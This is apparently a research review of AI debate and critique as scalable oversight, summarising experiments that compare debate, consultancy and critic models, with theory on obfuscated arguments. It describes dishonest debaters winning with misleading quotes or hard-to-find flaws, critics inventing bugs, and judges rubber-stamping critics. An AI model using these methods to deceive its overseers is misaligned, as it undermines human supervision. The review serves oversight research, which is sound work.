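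In three of the tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not: yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, QuALITY, and a version of the difficult science test GPQA in which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the answer. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters could: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA without the explanation, logic puzzles, questions about images, and school mathematics problems where the judge had to choose between two short computer programs. Every question had two possible answers.

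Debate beat assigned consultancy on all of these tasks. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no clear difference (p = 0.10) |
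| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions, and there was no clear difference on them (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues gave little weight to the results for Gemma 7B, which was probably too weak to follow the arguments, or for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters and so didn't need their oversight. For the other two judges, debate had a small benefit or none. The positive result for GPT-3.5 isn't strong evidence on its own. Even if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.037, assuming the comparisons were independent.

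On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it received the text and answered alone, even where debate helped. This was true even of Gemma 7B, which did not benefit from a debate about the text between two stronger models.

Judges made different mistakes when nothing was hidden from them. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The debater on the right side had often pointed out the actual flaw in the opponent's reasoning, but the judge had failed to act on it. A better critic would therefore have made little difference, unlike with the stories, where judges usually went wrong because nobody had shown them a decisive passage.

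These results come from prompted models that are now several generations old, and they may understate what debate could do even with those models. Kenton and colleagues suspected that developers had tuned the judges to answer questions directly, with little practice at weighing opposing cases. If so, direct answering had an advantage that some training in judging debates might remove.

### When the AI picks its side

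Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate by reusing existing transcripts rather than running new sessions. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer each question directly, then selected the consultancy transcripts in which the consultant had argued for that answer. For debate, they treated the debater arguing for that answer as the one that had chosen its side.

The consultant convinced judges about as easily when its answer was wrong as when it was right. Because its answer was usually right, agreeing with it was enough to make judges more accurate with consultancy than with debate on tasks where the text was hidden from them. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with debate and consultancy, and weaker judges were still more accurate with consultancy.

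Debate's advantage at exposing wrong choices is more impressive than it looks, because strong models tend to choose wrongly on questions that are harder than average. This advantage matters most in training. Someone who only wants the most accurate answer now from a mostly reliable model may do better by trusting the model.

### Finding evidence or checking arguments

If debate improves accuracy mainly when the judge cannot see the text, the judge may be benefiting from the passages the debaters find and hardly at all from their arguments. In a relevant test, Khan and colleagues had the experts send the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. In both debate and consultancy, accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because it gave the expert defending the wrong answer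 more ways to persuade. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because that format was more natural for human readers. Human judges also seem to have depended on the quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on quotes.

Kenton and colleagues took this as a sign that verified quotation contributes more to accuracy on QuALITY than argument does. They added that people supervising a much more capable system may have no comparable tool. The test doesn't isolate the value of rebuttal, because an expert who can only quote can choose misleading lines but can't state a falsehood. Removing the arguments therefore also removed the lies that a rebuttal is meant to expose. The test does show that, on these questions and with this judge, letting both sides argue lowered accuracy overall.

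Debate probably beat consultancy because two experts with opposite aims search the text differently from one. A consultant defending a wrong answer avoids the passage that would refute it, while an opponent looks for that passage. Giving the judge quotes from the story can't by itself explain the result, because consultants could quote from it too, and human consultants quoted more than debaters. This explanation fits the finding by Arnesen and colleagues, also on questions about hidden texts, that most of debate's lead over a single consultant came from hearing a case for each answer. The benefit would carry over to other problems where the evidence is too long to read, such as a large archive of company records, but it is different from helping a judge recognise a subtle error in plain view.

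Debate's lead over assigned consultancy on mathematics and logic is only limited evidence of that second benefit. These tasks had no text to retrieve, but assigned consultancy is a weak baseline on any task, and debate gained little over direct answering. In 2026, however, Elasky and colleagues found that debate did help on some coding and logic tasks where the judge could see the evidence, provided that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

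Hidden evidence doesn't guarantee an advantage for debate either. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* revisits an experiment from the original 2018 debate paper, in which a weak image classifier acts as the judge and sees only a small part of a picture. In the new version, the judge sees 4 of 36 squares. In consultancy, a consultant names what the picture shows and picks all four squares; in debate, it shares the choice with an adversary. With a judge initially trained only on randomly chosen squares, the consultant's answers became less accurate on all six sets of images as it optimised harder for the judge's approval, while accuracy under debate held steady.

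Debate's advantage disappeared when the judge learned from the squares that each protocol produced. On pictures of handwritten digits, a judge that saw the squares but not the proposed answer was right 95.8% of the time after consultancy and 92.3% after the best form of debate. With random squares, it had been right about 61% of the time. A judge that knows how a consultant selects evidence can apparently allow for the selection. But learning this took many pictures with known answers, and supervisors don't have known answers for the tasks where they most need help.

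### Letting the judge check a few claims

Stories suit debate partly because a computer can verify a quotation by comparing it with the text. Khan and colleagues warned that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story that supported the wrong answer. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), in which the judge could not see the image under discussion, raises the same concern about fluent but false descriptions of it. Most real supervisors can probably check some claims, but each check takes time or money.

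In 2026, a researcher tested this middle ground using page-length descriptions of three invented worlds. Two copies of the openly available Llama 3.3 70B read a description and debated questions about it, one defending the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. They held three debates on each of 106 questions. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It never saw the description, but after reading the debate it could ask another copy of the 70B model whether the text supported a particular claim, and that copy was supposed to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer.

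| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges made the fewest mistakes when they could not check anything. With two checks, the larger judge's wrong verdicts rose from about 6 to about 30 out of 318. The smaller judge's error rate rose less in proportion, and its increase with a single check could easily be due to chance. But in a smaller trial of 39 debates, the larger judge could make up to 20 checks and got every verdict right.

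Many of the new errors came from the checker, so these results do not show that a little verification is generally worse than none. In about 60% of the cases that the larger judge got right without checks but wrong with them, it had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the checker had replied that the claim was false. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but did not mention whether there was a dispute. The checker should have replied "not addressed" but replied "no", and the honest debater lost credibility as a result.

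Judges made very few errors even without any checks, whereas judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments did much worse when they had only arguments to go on. The wording of the answers may partly explain the difference. In the published sample question, the right answer cites a year and a percentage, while the wrong answer is vaguer. The researcher did not measure how often a judge could pick the right answer without reading a debate, so the debates may account for only part of the judges' accuracy. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so we can't tell from it whether limited checking helps debate more or less than it helps a judge facing one expert.

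About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes were of a different kind, which a better checker would not prevent. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim the dishonest debater had made, received a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that an ideal judge can need to inspect very little of a debate's transcript. But an ideal judge inspects the points on which the answer depends, and Llama 3 8B often picked others. An opponent could have pointed out that the confirmed claim was irrelevant, but in this experiment the debate had already ended when the judge began to check.

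## What a critic's objection adds

When the judge can already see all the evidence, a critic can help only by pointing out something the judge has overlooked or misread, such as the two back-to-back meetings that break the room program. The critic signal is the information in the critic's verdict and reasons that the judge did not already have. A critic that invents bugs can make the judge's decisions worse.

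### Critiques written for people

OpenAI researchers studied written critiques before anyone tried full debates on tasks of this kind. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to find flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Paid evaluators listed every flaw they could find, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. Those with critiques listed about 50% more flaws. When a summary contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide, evaluators found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

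People who see a list of criticisms might approve them all. To check for this, the writers of the misleading summaries reviewed the evaluators' lists. They considered 71% of the criticisms valid when the evaluators had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. But the evaluators still missed more than half of the planted flaws. They were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so the critiques may have helped partly by pointing them to text they would otherwise have skipped.

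Saunders and colleagues also found that models were better at telling that a summary was flawed than at explaining the flaw, with no clear sign that the gap narrowed in larger models. This matters for debate because a judge who gets a verdict without a reason has nothing to check and can only trust or distrust it.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then to rate critiques of the altered programs. They used the ratings to train CriticGPT, which is based on GPT-4. On ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about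 50 minutes on each program.

CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would be best for training. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first evaluator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second evaluator who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second evaluators without critiques did so in 6% of cases. This difference probably overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the evaluators with critiques saw only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

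Both papers mainly measured how many flaws people found. A judge who hands out rewards also has to accept correct answers, and a convincing false objection makes that harder. McAleese and colleagues thought that a single critique might be much weaker than an interactive procedure such as consultancy or debate. Early comparisons of such procedures, on tasks where nothing was hidden from an AI judge, gave little support to that idea.

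### When both debaters are wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debates without assigned sides. The debaters wrote their own answers, and a weaker model judged them and could rule that both were right or both wrong. GPT-5-mini debated with the smaller GPT-5-nano as judge, and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The tasks were Python programming problems from BigCodeBench+, which the researchers had adapted from an existing collection, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. After answering, the debaters gave two rounds of speeches, writing simultaneously in each round.

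Debate was less accurate than the matching form of consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and equally accurate in four. It was more accurate in only one, where the researchers kept the highest-scoring of four candidate speeches. Judges generally did no worse when they saw only the answers.

The most serious failure occurred on programming problems where both GPT-5-mini debaters had written faulty programs. The judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after hearing from two separate consultants. These cases account for most of the difference in false positive rates described earlier, so the two results are not independent evidence against debate.

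Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a room program, and both programs mishandle back-to-back meetings by counting the start of the second before the end of the first. Bob objects that Alice's program might fail on an empty list, and Alice shows that it doesn't. To the judge, this exchange looks like evidence of careful checking, but neither debater has mentioned back-to-back meetings. The researchers also saw early signs that judges tended to rule both answers right, which fits better with judges being swayed by plausible arguments in general than with their believing that exactly one side must be right.

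Debates between two proposers changed 21% of the verdicts the judge reached from the answers alone, and 76% of those changes reduced accuracy. Speeches by two consultants changed only 4.6%.

Elasky and colleagues later dropped debates between two proposers because debaters judged only on their own final answers had no incentive to engage with each other. But this lack of incentive can't explain all of February's results, because debates with one proposer and one critic also lost to consultancy in five of their eight comparisons.

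Faulty labels may explain some of the rest. The February experiments used automatic tests to decide which programs were right, and Elasky and colleagues later abandoned BigCodeBench because too many of its labels were wrong. One of its tasks was to produce a series of values covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, the correct number of values is ten, but the test required nine. Two debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted both. The test marked both wrong, so the judge appeared to have failed when the test was at fault. The researchers had repaired many tasks before running the February experiments, but they changed 768 of the original 1,140 after a fuller review. Since they then moved to other data, we don't know how much of the gap between 11% and 62% would remain with correct labels.

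### A critic free to agree

In May, Elasky and Nakasako, now working with Goyal, reported much better results for debate. One model proposed an answer, and a second copy of the model decided whether to agree with it. Both then had more turns to speak before the judge ruled on the answer. The baseline was multi-turn open consultancy, using the same answers wherever possible.

The experiments used two new sets of tasks, competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the earlier grid puzzles. Each of the five pairings had a stronger model, which served as both proposer and critic, and a weaker judge from the same developer. In the table, "solved alone" is the share of tasks that each model answered correctly by itself. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the reported error counts.

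| Stronger model / judge | Tasks | Solved alone | Debate's gain in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted after consultancy | Wrong answers accepted after debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 71% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 61% | 33% |
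| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. The last two pairings were each tested on nearly 1,000 programming problems, so the experiment would probably have shown a gain of more than about three to five points in either.

Where debate helped, it did so mostly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers. Judges already rejected few right answers after consultancy, and debate barely changed that. On the puzzles, judges who accepted a wrong answer had almost always adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it, without testing the rule on the examples. A consultant's explanation encourages this mistake, while a critic can offer a different rule or point to an example that doesn't fit the proposer's rule.

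Compared with single-shot consultancy, adding the critic's first response helped the Opus models and the larger Qwen pair in different ways. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected too many right answers, about a third of them. The critic's response raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 percentage points, but also raised its acceptance of wrong answers by about 9. As expected, the critic's response lowered the larger Qwen pair's acceptance of wrong answers by 35 points and hardly changed its acceptance of right answers.

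For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues regard the 7.3-point lead under simpler instructions as the more reliable estimate. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through the program itself. The researchers were surprised to find that this advice made the judge's verdicts in consultancy worse. With the simpler instructions and a judge as large as the debaters, the lead fell to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so those gains may be inflated too.

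One judge, following the original instructions, rejected a correct program that the critic had also endorsed. The judge argued that a line of code would overwrite the last item of a list whenever an index was −1, but the line above allowed that code to run only when the index was not −1.

The second-consultant test mentioned earlier suggests that extra computation alone does not explain debate's lead on code. For the larger Qwen pair, adding a second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). For the smaller pair, it lowered macro-F1 from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003). Debate scored 0.833 with the larger pair, so a second consultant is clearly no substitute for a critic. But these results don't show that a critic is the best use of the extra computation, because a second consultant never examines the first one's program. A fairer comparison might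 be with a judge that checks the same answer several times. Even without repeated checks, the larger Qwen judge scored 0.805 in consultancy, close to debate's score.

### A critic better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge also checks the critic's objection rather than summarising it.

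They measured the first by treating the critic's decision to agree or disagree as a verdict and scoring it like the judge's. They used macro-F1, but the simple share of correct verdicts shows the same pattern. The next table gives that share for the critic and for the judge without any speeches, along with how often the judge checked for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Stronger model / judge | Critic right | Judge right, answer only | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
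|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 78% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 76% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 89% | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 80% | 83% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 76% | 75% | 67% | 53% |

The critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge in the three pairings where debate helped. In the other two pairings, the critic was slightly less accurate than the judge or about as accurate.

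A critic that is better at checking answers than at producing them may still add little, because the judge can have the same advantage. Checking is often easier than producing, and the hope for debate rests partly on this difference. If the difference were enough, all five pairings would have succeeded, since the stronger models solved 61% to 74% of the tasks but correctly assessed 76% to 91% of the proposed answers. The larger gpt-oss model solved 68% of the programming problems and correctly assessed about 80% of the proposed programs. Its judge solved only 59% but correctly assessed about 83% of the programs without help, so the critic had little to add.

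In the Gemini pair, by contrast, the judge could gain a lot from the critic. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 13% of the puzzles, and its verdicts were 15 points less accurate than the critic's.

In all three successful pairings, judges who had seen the critic's case scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. The first half of the proposed condition is therefore almost a matter of arithmetic, because a judge that ends up about as accurate as the critic will improve by roughly the critic's initial lead. It is also unclear what the judge contributes, since a developer could have got almost the same labels by using the critic's verdicts directly.

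How much the judge's own checking matters depends on whether the critic is trustworthy. These critics were free to agree and were prompted to be accurate. If a developer can rely on a critic to be accurate, the judge is nearly redundant. Scalable oversight is meant for cases where the developer can't. In those cases, the judge's checking is the only protection against a critic that lies or makes a confident mistake.

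### Checking an objection or repeating it

A problem called "Construct a tree" shows how a critic can help. Given n and s, the program has to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, where each point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when every other point hangs directly from the root. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than n, so if asked for a total of 3 with three points, it would still build a tree, although the smallest possible total is 5.

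Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, marked each check as passed in a table, and accepted the program. None of these checks tested the faulty condition. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge derived it again, traced the program with three points and a total of 3, and rejected it. Elasky and colleagues observe that the judge did not have to become an expert programmer, because the critic had reduced the question to one small case.

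The smaller gpt-oss model failed in a similar situation. The program it was judging should have printed 1 for an input of 0, but printed 4. The critic named this input, though it misreported the output as 0. The judge then made a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not have. It dismissed the objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The checking rates in the table come from a broader review, in which Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Tracing the code, building a counterexample or solving the task independently counted as checking, but restating a debater's claim did not. For the smaller gpt-oss model, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and to 16% when it saw only the critic's first response. No person has checked Claude Opus's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but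 labelling errors are unlikely to explain a fall that large.

It is less clear that this fall caused debate to fail, because the judge's macro-F1 stayed about the same even though it checked far less often. One possible reason is that the critic was about as accurate as the judge, so relying on it didn't lower the judge's score. If so, the same judge, checking just as rarely, might have gained a lot from a better critic. The five pairings can't show whether this is true, because both parts of the condition held in all three successes and neither held in the two failures. Testing them separately would require pairing a superior critic with a judge that doesn't check, or a critic that isn't superior with a judge that does.

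Five pairings are also a small sample for a general rule. Even if the critic's lead were unrelated to debate's success, there would be a one in ten chance that the three pairings where debate succeeded were also the three with the largest leads. The type of task could explain the result instead, since debate helped in both puzzle pairings but in only one of the three coding pairings.

### When the critic is wrong

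Critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of debates. Less often, they objected to a right one, in 3% to 11% of debates about code and fewer than 2% of debates about puzzles. The judge can check a claim about a puzzle against several worked examples but can't run a program, so a false account of what the program does can look convincing. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program but left out a step that reduced a counter, and so predicted the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace.

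Elasky and colleagues found that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (how often it classified answers correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair. They concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to check both sides.

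That conclusion is slightly too strong. A judge that copied every verdict would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, so these judges must have overruled a mistaken critic fairly often. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder tasks, where the judge would do badly anyway. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how the same judge did on the same answers without a critic. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect checking rates for the larger Qwen judge. Those rates cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct, and a judge can carry out the checking steps while still being swayed by the critic.

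The models' common origins may make matters worse, because all three could share a blind spot. In every pairing, the critic was a copy of the proposer and the judge came from the same model family. A commenter on the post suggested that using different families might change the results in either direction. A judge may follow a related model's arguments more easily, but an unrelated critic may notice errors that the whole family overlooks. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were the more likely problem and promised to run the experiment with different families.

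### A test on mathematics

In June, Elasky and colleagues added mathematical olympiad problems, using both Qwen pairs and the gpt-oss pair, which let them test whether the proposed condition held on tasks that hadn't been used to form it. Debate had failed for the gpt-oss pair on code, but on mathematics it beat multi-turn consultancy, and the researchers counted it as a success. This result at first looks like a problem for the condition.

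The condition, however, concerns what the critic adds for a judge that otherwise sees only the answer. Debate gained nothing for gpt-oss by that standard, since it only matched single-shot consultancy. This is consistent with the idea that the gpt-oss critic adds little for its judge in both mathematics and code.

The larger Qwen pair also gained from debate on mathematics, but the size of the gain again depended heavily on the baseline. Debate led multi-turn consultancy by 15.5 points and single-shot consultancy by 4.9. For the smaller Qwen pair, debate trailed single-shot consultancy by 5.0 points. Debate was clearly ahead of single-shot consultancy in four of the eight combinations of models and tasks: both puzzle pairings, and the larger Qwen pair on code and mathematics.

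This supports the condition only indirectly. The June post doesn't report the critics' accuracy on mathematics or the judges' checking rates, so the reader has to infer a critic's lead from the same gains it is supposed to predict.

In mathematics, an objection could also be correct without showing that the final answer was wrong. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, but models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. Elasky and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised the answers, so they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, but the same thing happened. A real error in such a solution is a good reason to distrust the reasoning, but a judge who rejects the final answer because of it will be wrong. Elasky and colleagues suggest grading the solution against a list of specific requirements instead, so that each objection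 is about something the judge has to decide.

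## Whether further rounds of argument change the verdict

In a full debate, the proposer replies to the critic's first response, the critic answers the reply, and the judge reads everything before ruling. In theory, these later speeches are what let a weak judge supervise a much stronger system, but they have barely changed the verdict in the experiments that have isolated them.

### What each round adds in theory

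Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to explain the value of extra rounds. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one debater may make a single statement, the judge can handle the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check. A very large sudoku, for example, may be hard to fill in but is easy to check once completed. Single-shot consultancy is closest to this case.

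Once Bob may respond, Alice needs a statement that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies. Irving and colleagues write this as ∃x∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) to the formula and moves debate up one level in a hierarchy of problem classes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves is one example. Computer scientists believe that the extra turns let debate solve more problems, but nobody has proved it.

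Counting prime numbers shows how the turns narrow a dispute. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and points to it. Alice splits that range too, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks the second part, and Alice claims one prime in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to say 15 is prime. The judge, who has so far only checked that her figures add up, notes that 15 is 3 times 5 and rules against her.

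Each exchange halves the disputed range, so a dispute about the first billion numbers would take about 30 exchanges. If the debate stopped after Bob's first objection, the judge would still have half a billion numbers to count. The longer transcript need not take much longer to judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits an ideal judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

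Later turns can also reverse a verdict. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge would probably favour Bali after Bob's first speech, Alaska after Alice's objection and Bali again after Bob's reply.

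These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues presented them as analogies and did not expect real machine learning systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### When neither debater can find the error

Narrowing a dispute works only if Bob, the honest debater, knows which claim to challenge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. It reports that dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Its simplest illustration of these obfuscated arguments uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. An efficient test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest Alice can claim that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. Bob knows that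 one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. Splitting the range again does not help him, and however long the debate goes on, the claim that finally reaches the judge will almost always be true.

The judge can't distrust every long argument, because honest ones may look the same as dishonest ones. In the physics debates, outlines of honest arguments contained around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the conclusion. A dishonest opponent could therefore say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw when the argument is wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believed that many important decisions could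 not be justified by either kind of argument.

Barnes and Christiano had more success with another problem that longer debates create. A dishonest debater can make an ambiguous statement early on and later claim whichever meaning is more convenient. They addressed this by saving a copy of the debater when it made the statement. The opponent can question this copy later, and because the copy has not seen the rest of the debate, it cannot fit its answers to the current dispute.

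*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds to obfuscated arguments with a form of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose that one of her ten smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified version with only one level, Alice can bet that one of these estimates is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing, and an argument whose flaw nobody can find no longer wins her the debate.

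This protection also makes it harder for honest provers to win. If Bob gives ten independent claims a 90% chance each, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%, so mild doubts about many steps can defeat a correct argument that needs every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities. If she has only unstable arguments, the protocol errs toward rejecting a true answer rather than accepting a false one. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. The protocol reduces the problem of obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't help with the decisions Barnes and Christiano worried about, which may have no sufficiently robust argument.

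*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob can check one of her supporting papers at random and have at least a 25% chance of finding an error. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to error.

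Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that an honest Bob wins on average, with a strategy that may depend on Alice's. But the new protocol needs many more debates as the argument gets deeper. If each paper's reliability depends on further papers in the same way, Bob's chance of reaching an error falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16 after two levels and 1 in 64 after three. Being 95% sure of catching Alice at three levels would take about 190 debates, still far fewer than the 970,000 or so checks needed to examine every claim at the third level if there are 99 claims under each one. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can substantially reduce the number of debates needed without assuming something about how human judgements work.

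### Tests with hidden or barely read texts

Most experiments with real judges can't show what later rounds contribute, because they compare debates and consultancies of similar length. Khan and colleagues, for instance, ran three rounds of both in their main comparison.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debate limited to a single turn. Fourteen writers read long stories and argued for a right or a wrong answer to each question, using at most 500 characters plus one to three passages from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the story. They did best when they also saw the selected passages without the arguments, and worst when they saw only the story. The writers had worked independently, so their arguments didn't point out each other's weaknesses. Parrish and colleagues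 suggested that debate might need more than one turn to be useful.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* tested whether a second round of argument makes judges more accurate. New writers attacked arguments from an earlier study and quoted further passages in support. Judges ruled twice, before and after seeing these counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 72.8% of the time before and 72.2% after. A comparison group that saw the passages but no arguments scored 74.8% both times.

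Judges could also abstain. When the researchers increased the reward for abstaining, the share of correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the counter-arguments. The share also rose without any arguments, from 63.3% to 66.7%, so most of the increase probably came from the additional passages or from a second look at the question. With abstentions excluded, no difference in accuracy between groups or rounds was statistically significant. The experiment is weak evidence about longer debates, because it ended after one set of counter-arguments and the original writers never replied.

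A further round has a more obvious use when the text is hidden from the judge, because the debaters can quote new passages, but this doesn't necessarily improve the verdict. Arnesen and colleagues trained one model for single-turn debates about hidden texts and compared it with their models for two-turn debates. Judges were equally accurate in both formats, although they saw different amounts of the text.

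Michael and colleagues warned that on some questions, debaters who both use their best strategy might make arguments too complex for the judge to follow, so the debate would end in stalemate. More rounds might make this worse if the debaters keep introducing new points instead of narrowing the dispute.

### Four formats for the same answers

In the most informative test, Elasky and colleagues asked judges to rule on the same answers in four formats, which varied in whether they included a critic and whether they included later speeches. The two formats without a critic were single-shot and multi-turn consultancy. In the other two, the judge saw either only the critic's opening response or a full debate.

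In the full debates, the critic first stated whether it agreed with the answer and why. Two rounds of speeches followed, and in each round the proposer and the critic wrote simultaneously. The proposer could answer the critic's opening in the first round, and the critic could answer that defence in the second, but the proposer could not reply to the critic's final speech. Neither side could change its position.

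For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, the judge's macro-F1 scores were:

| | No later speeches | Two rounds of later speeches |
|---|---:|---:|
| No critic | 0.641 | 0.535 |
| Critic | 0.709 | 0.690 |

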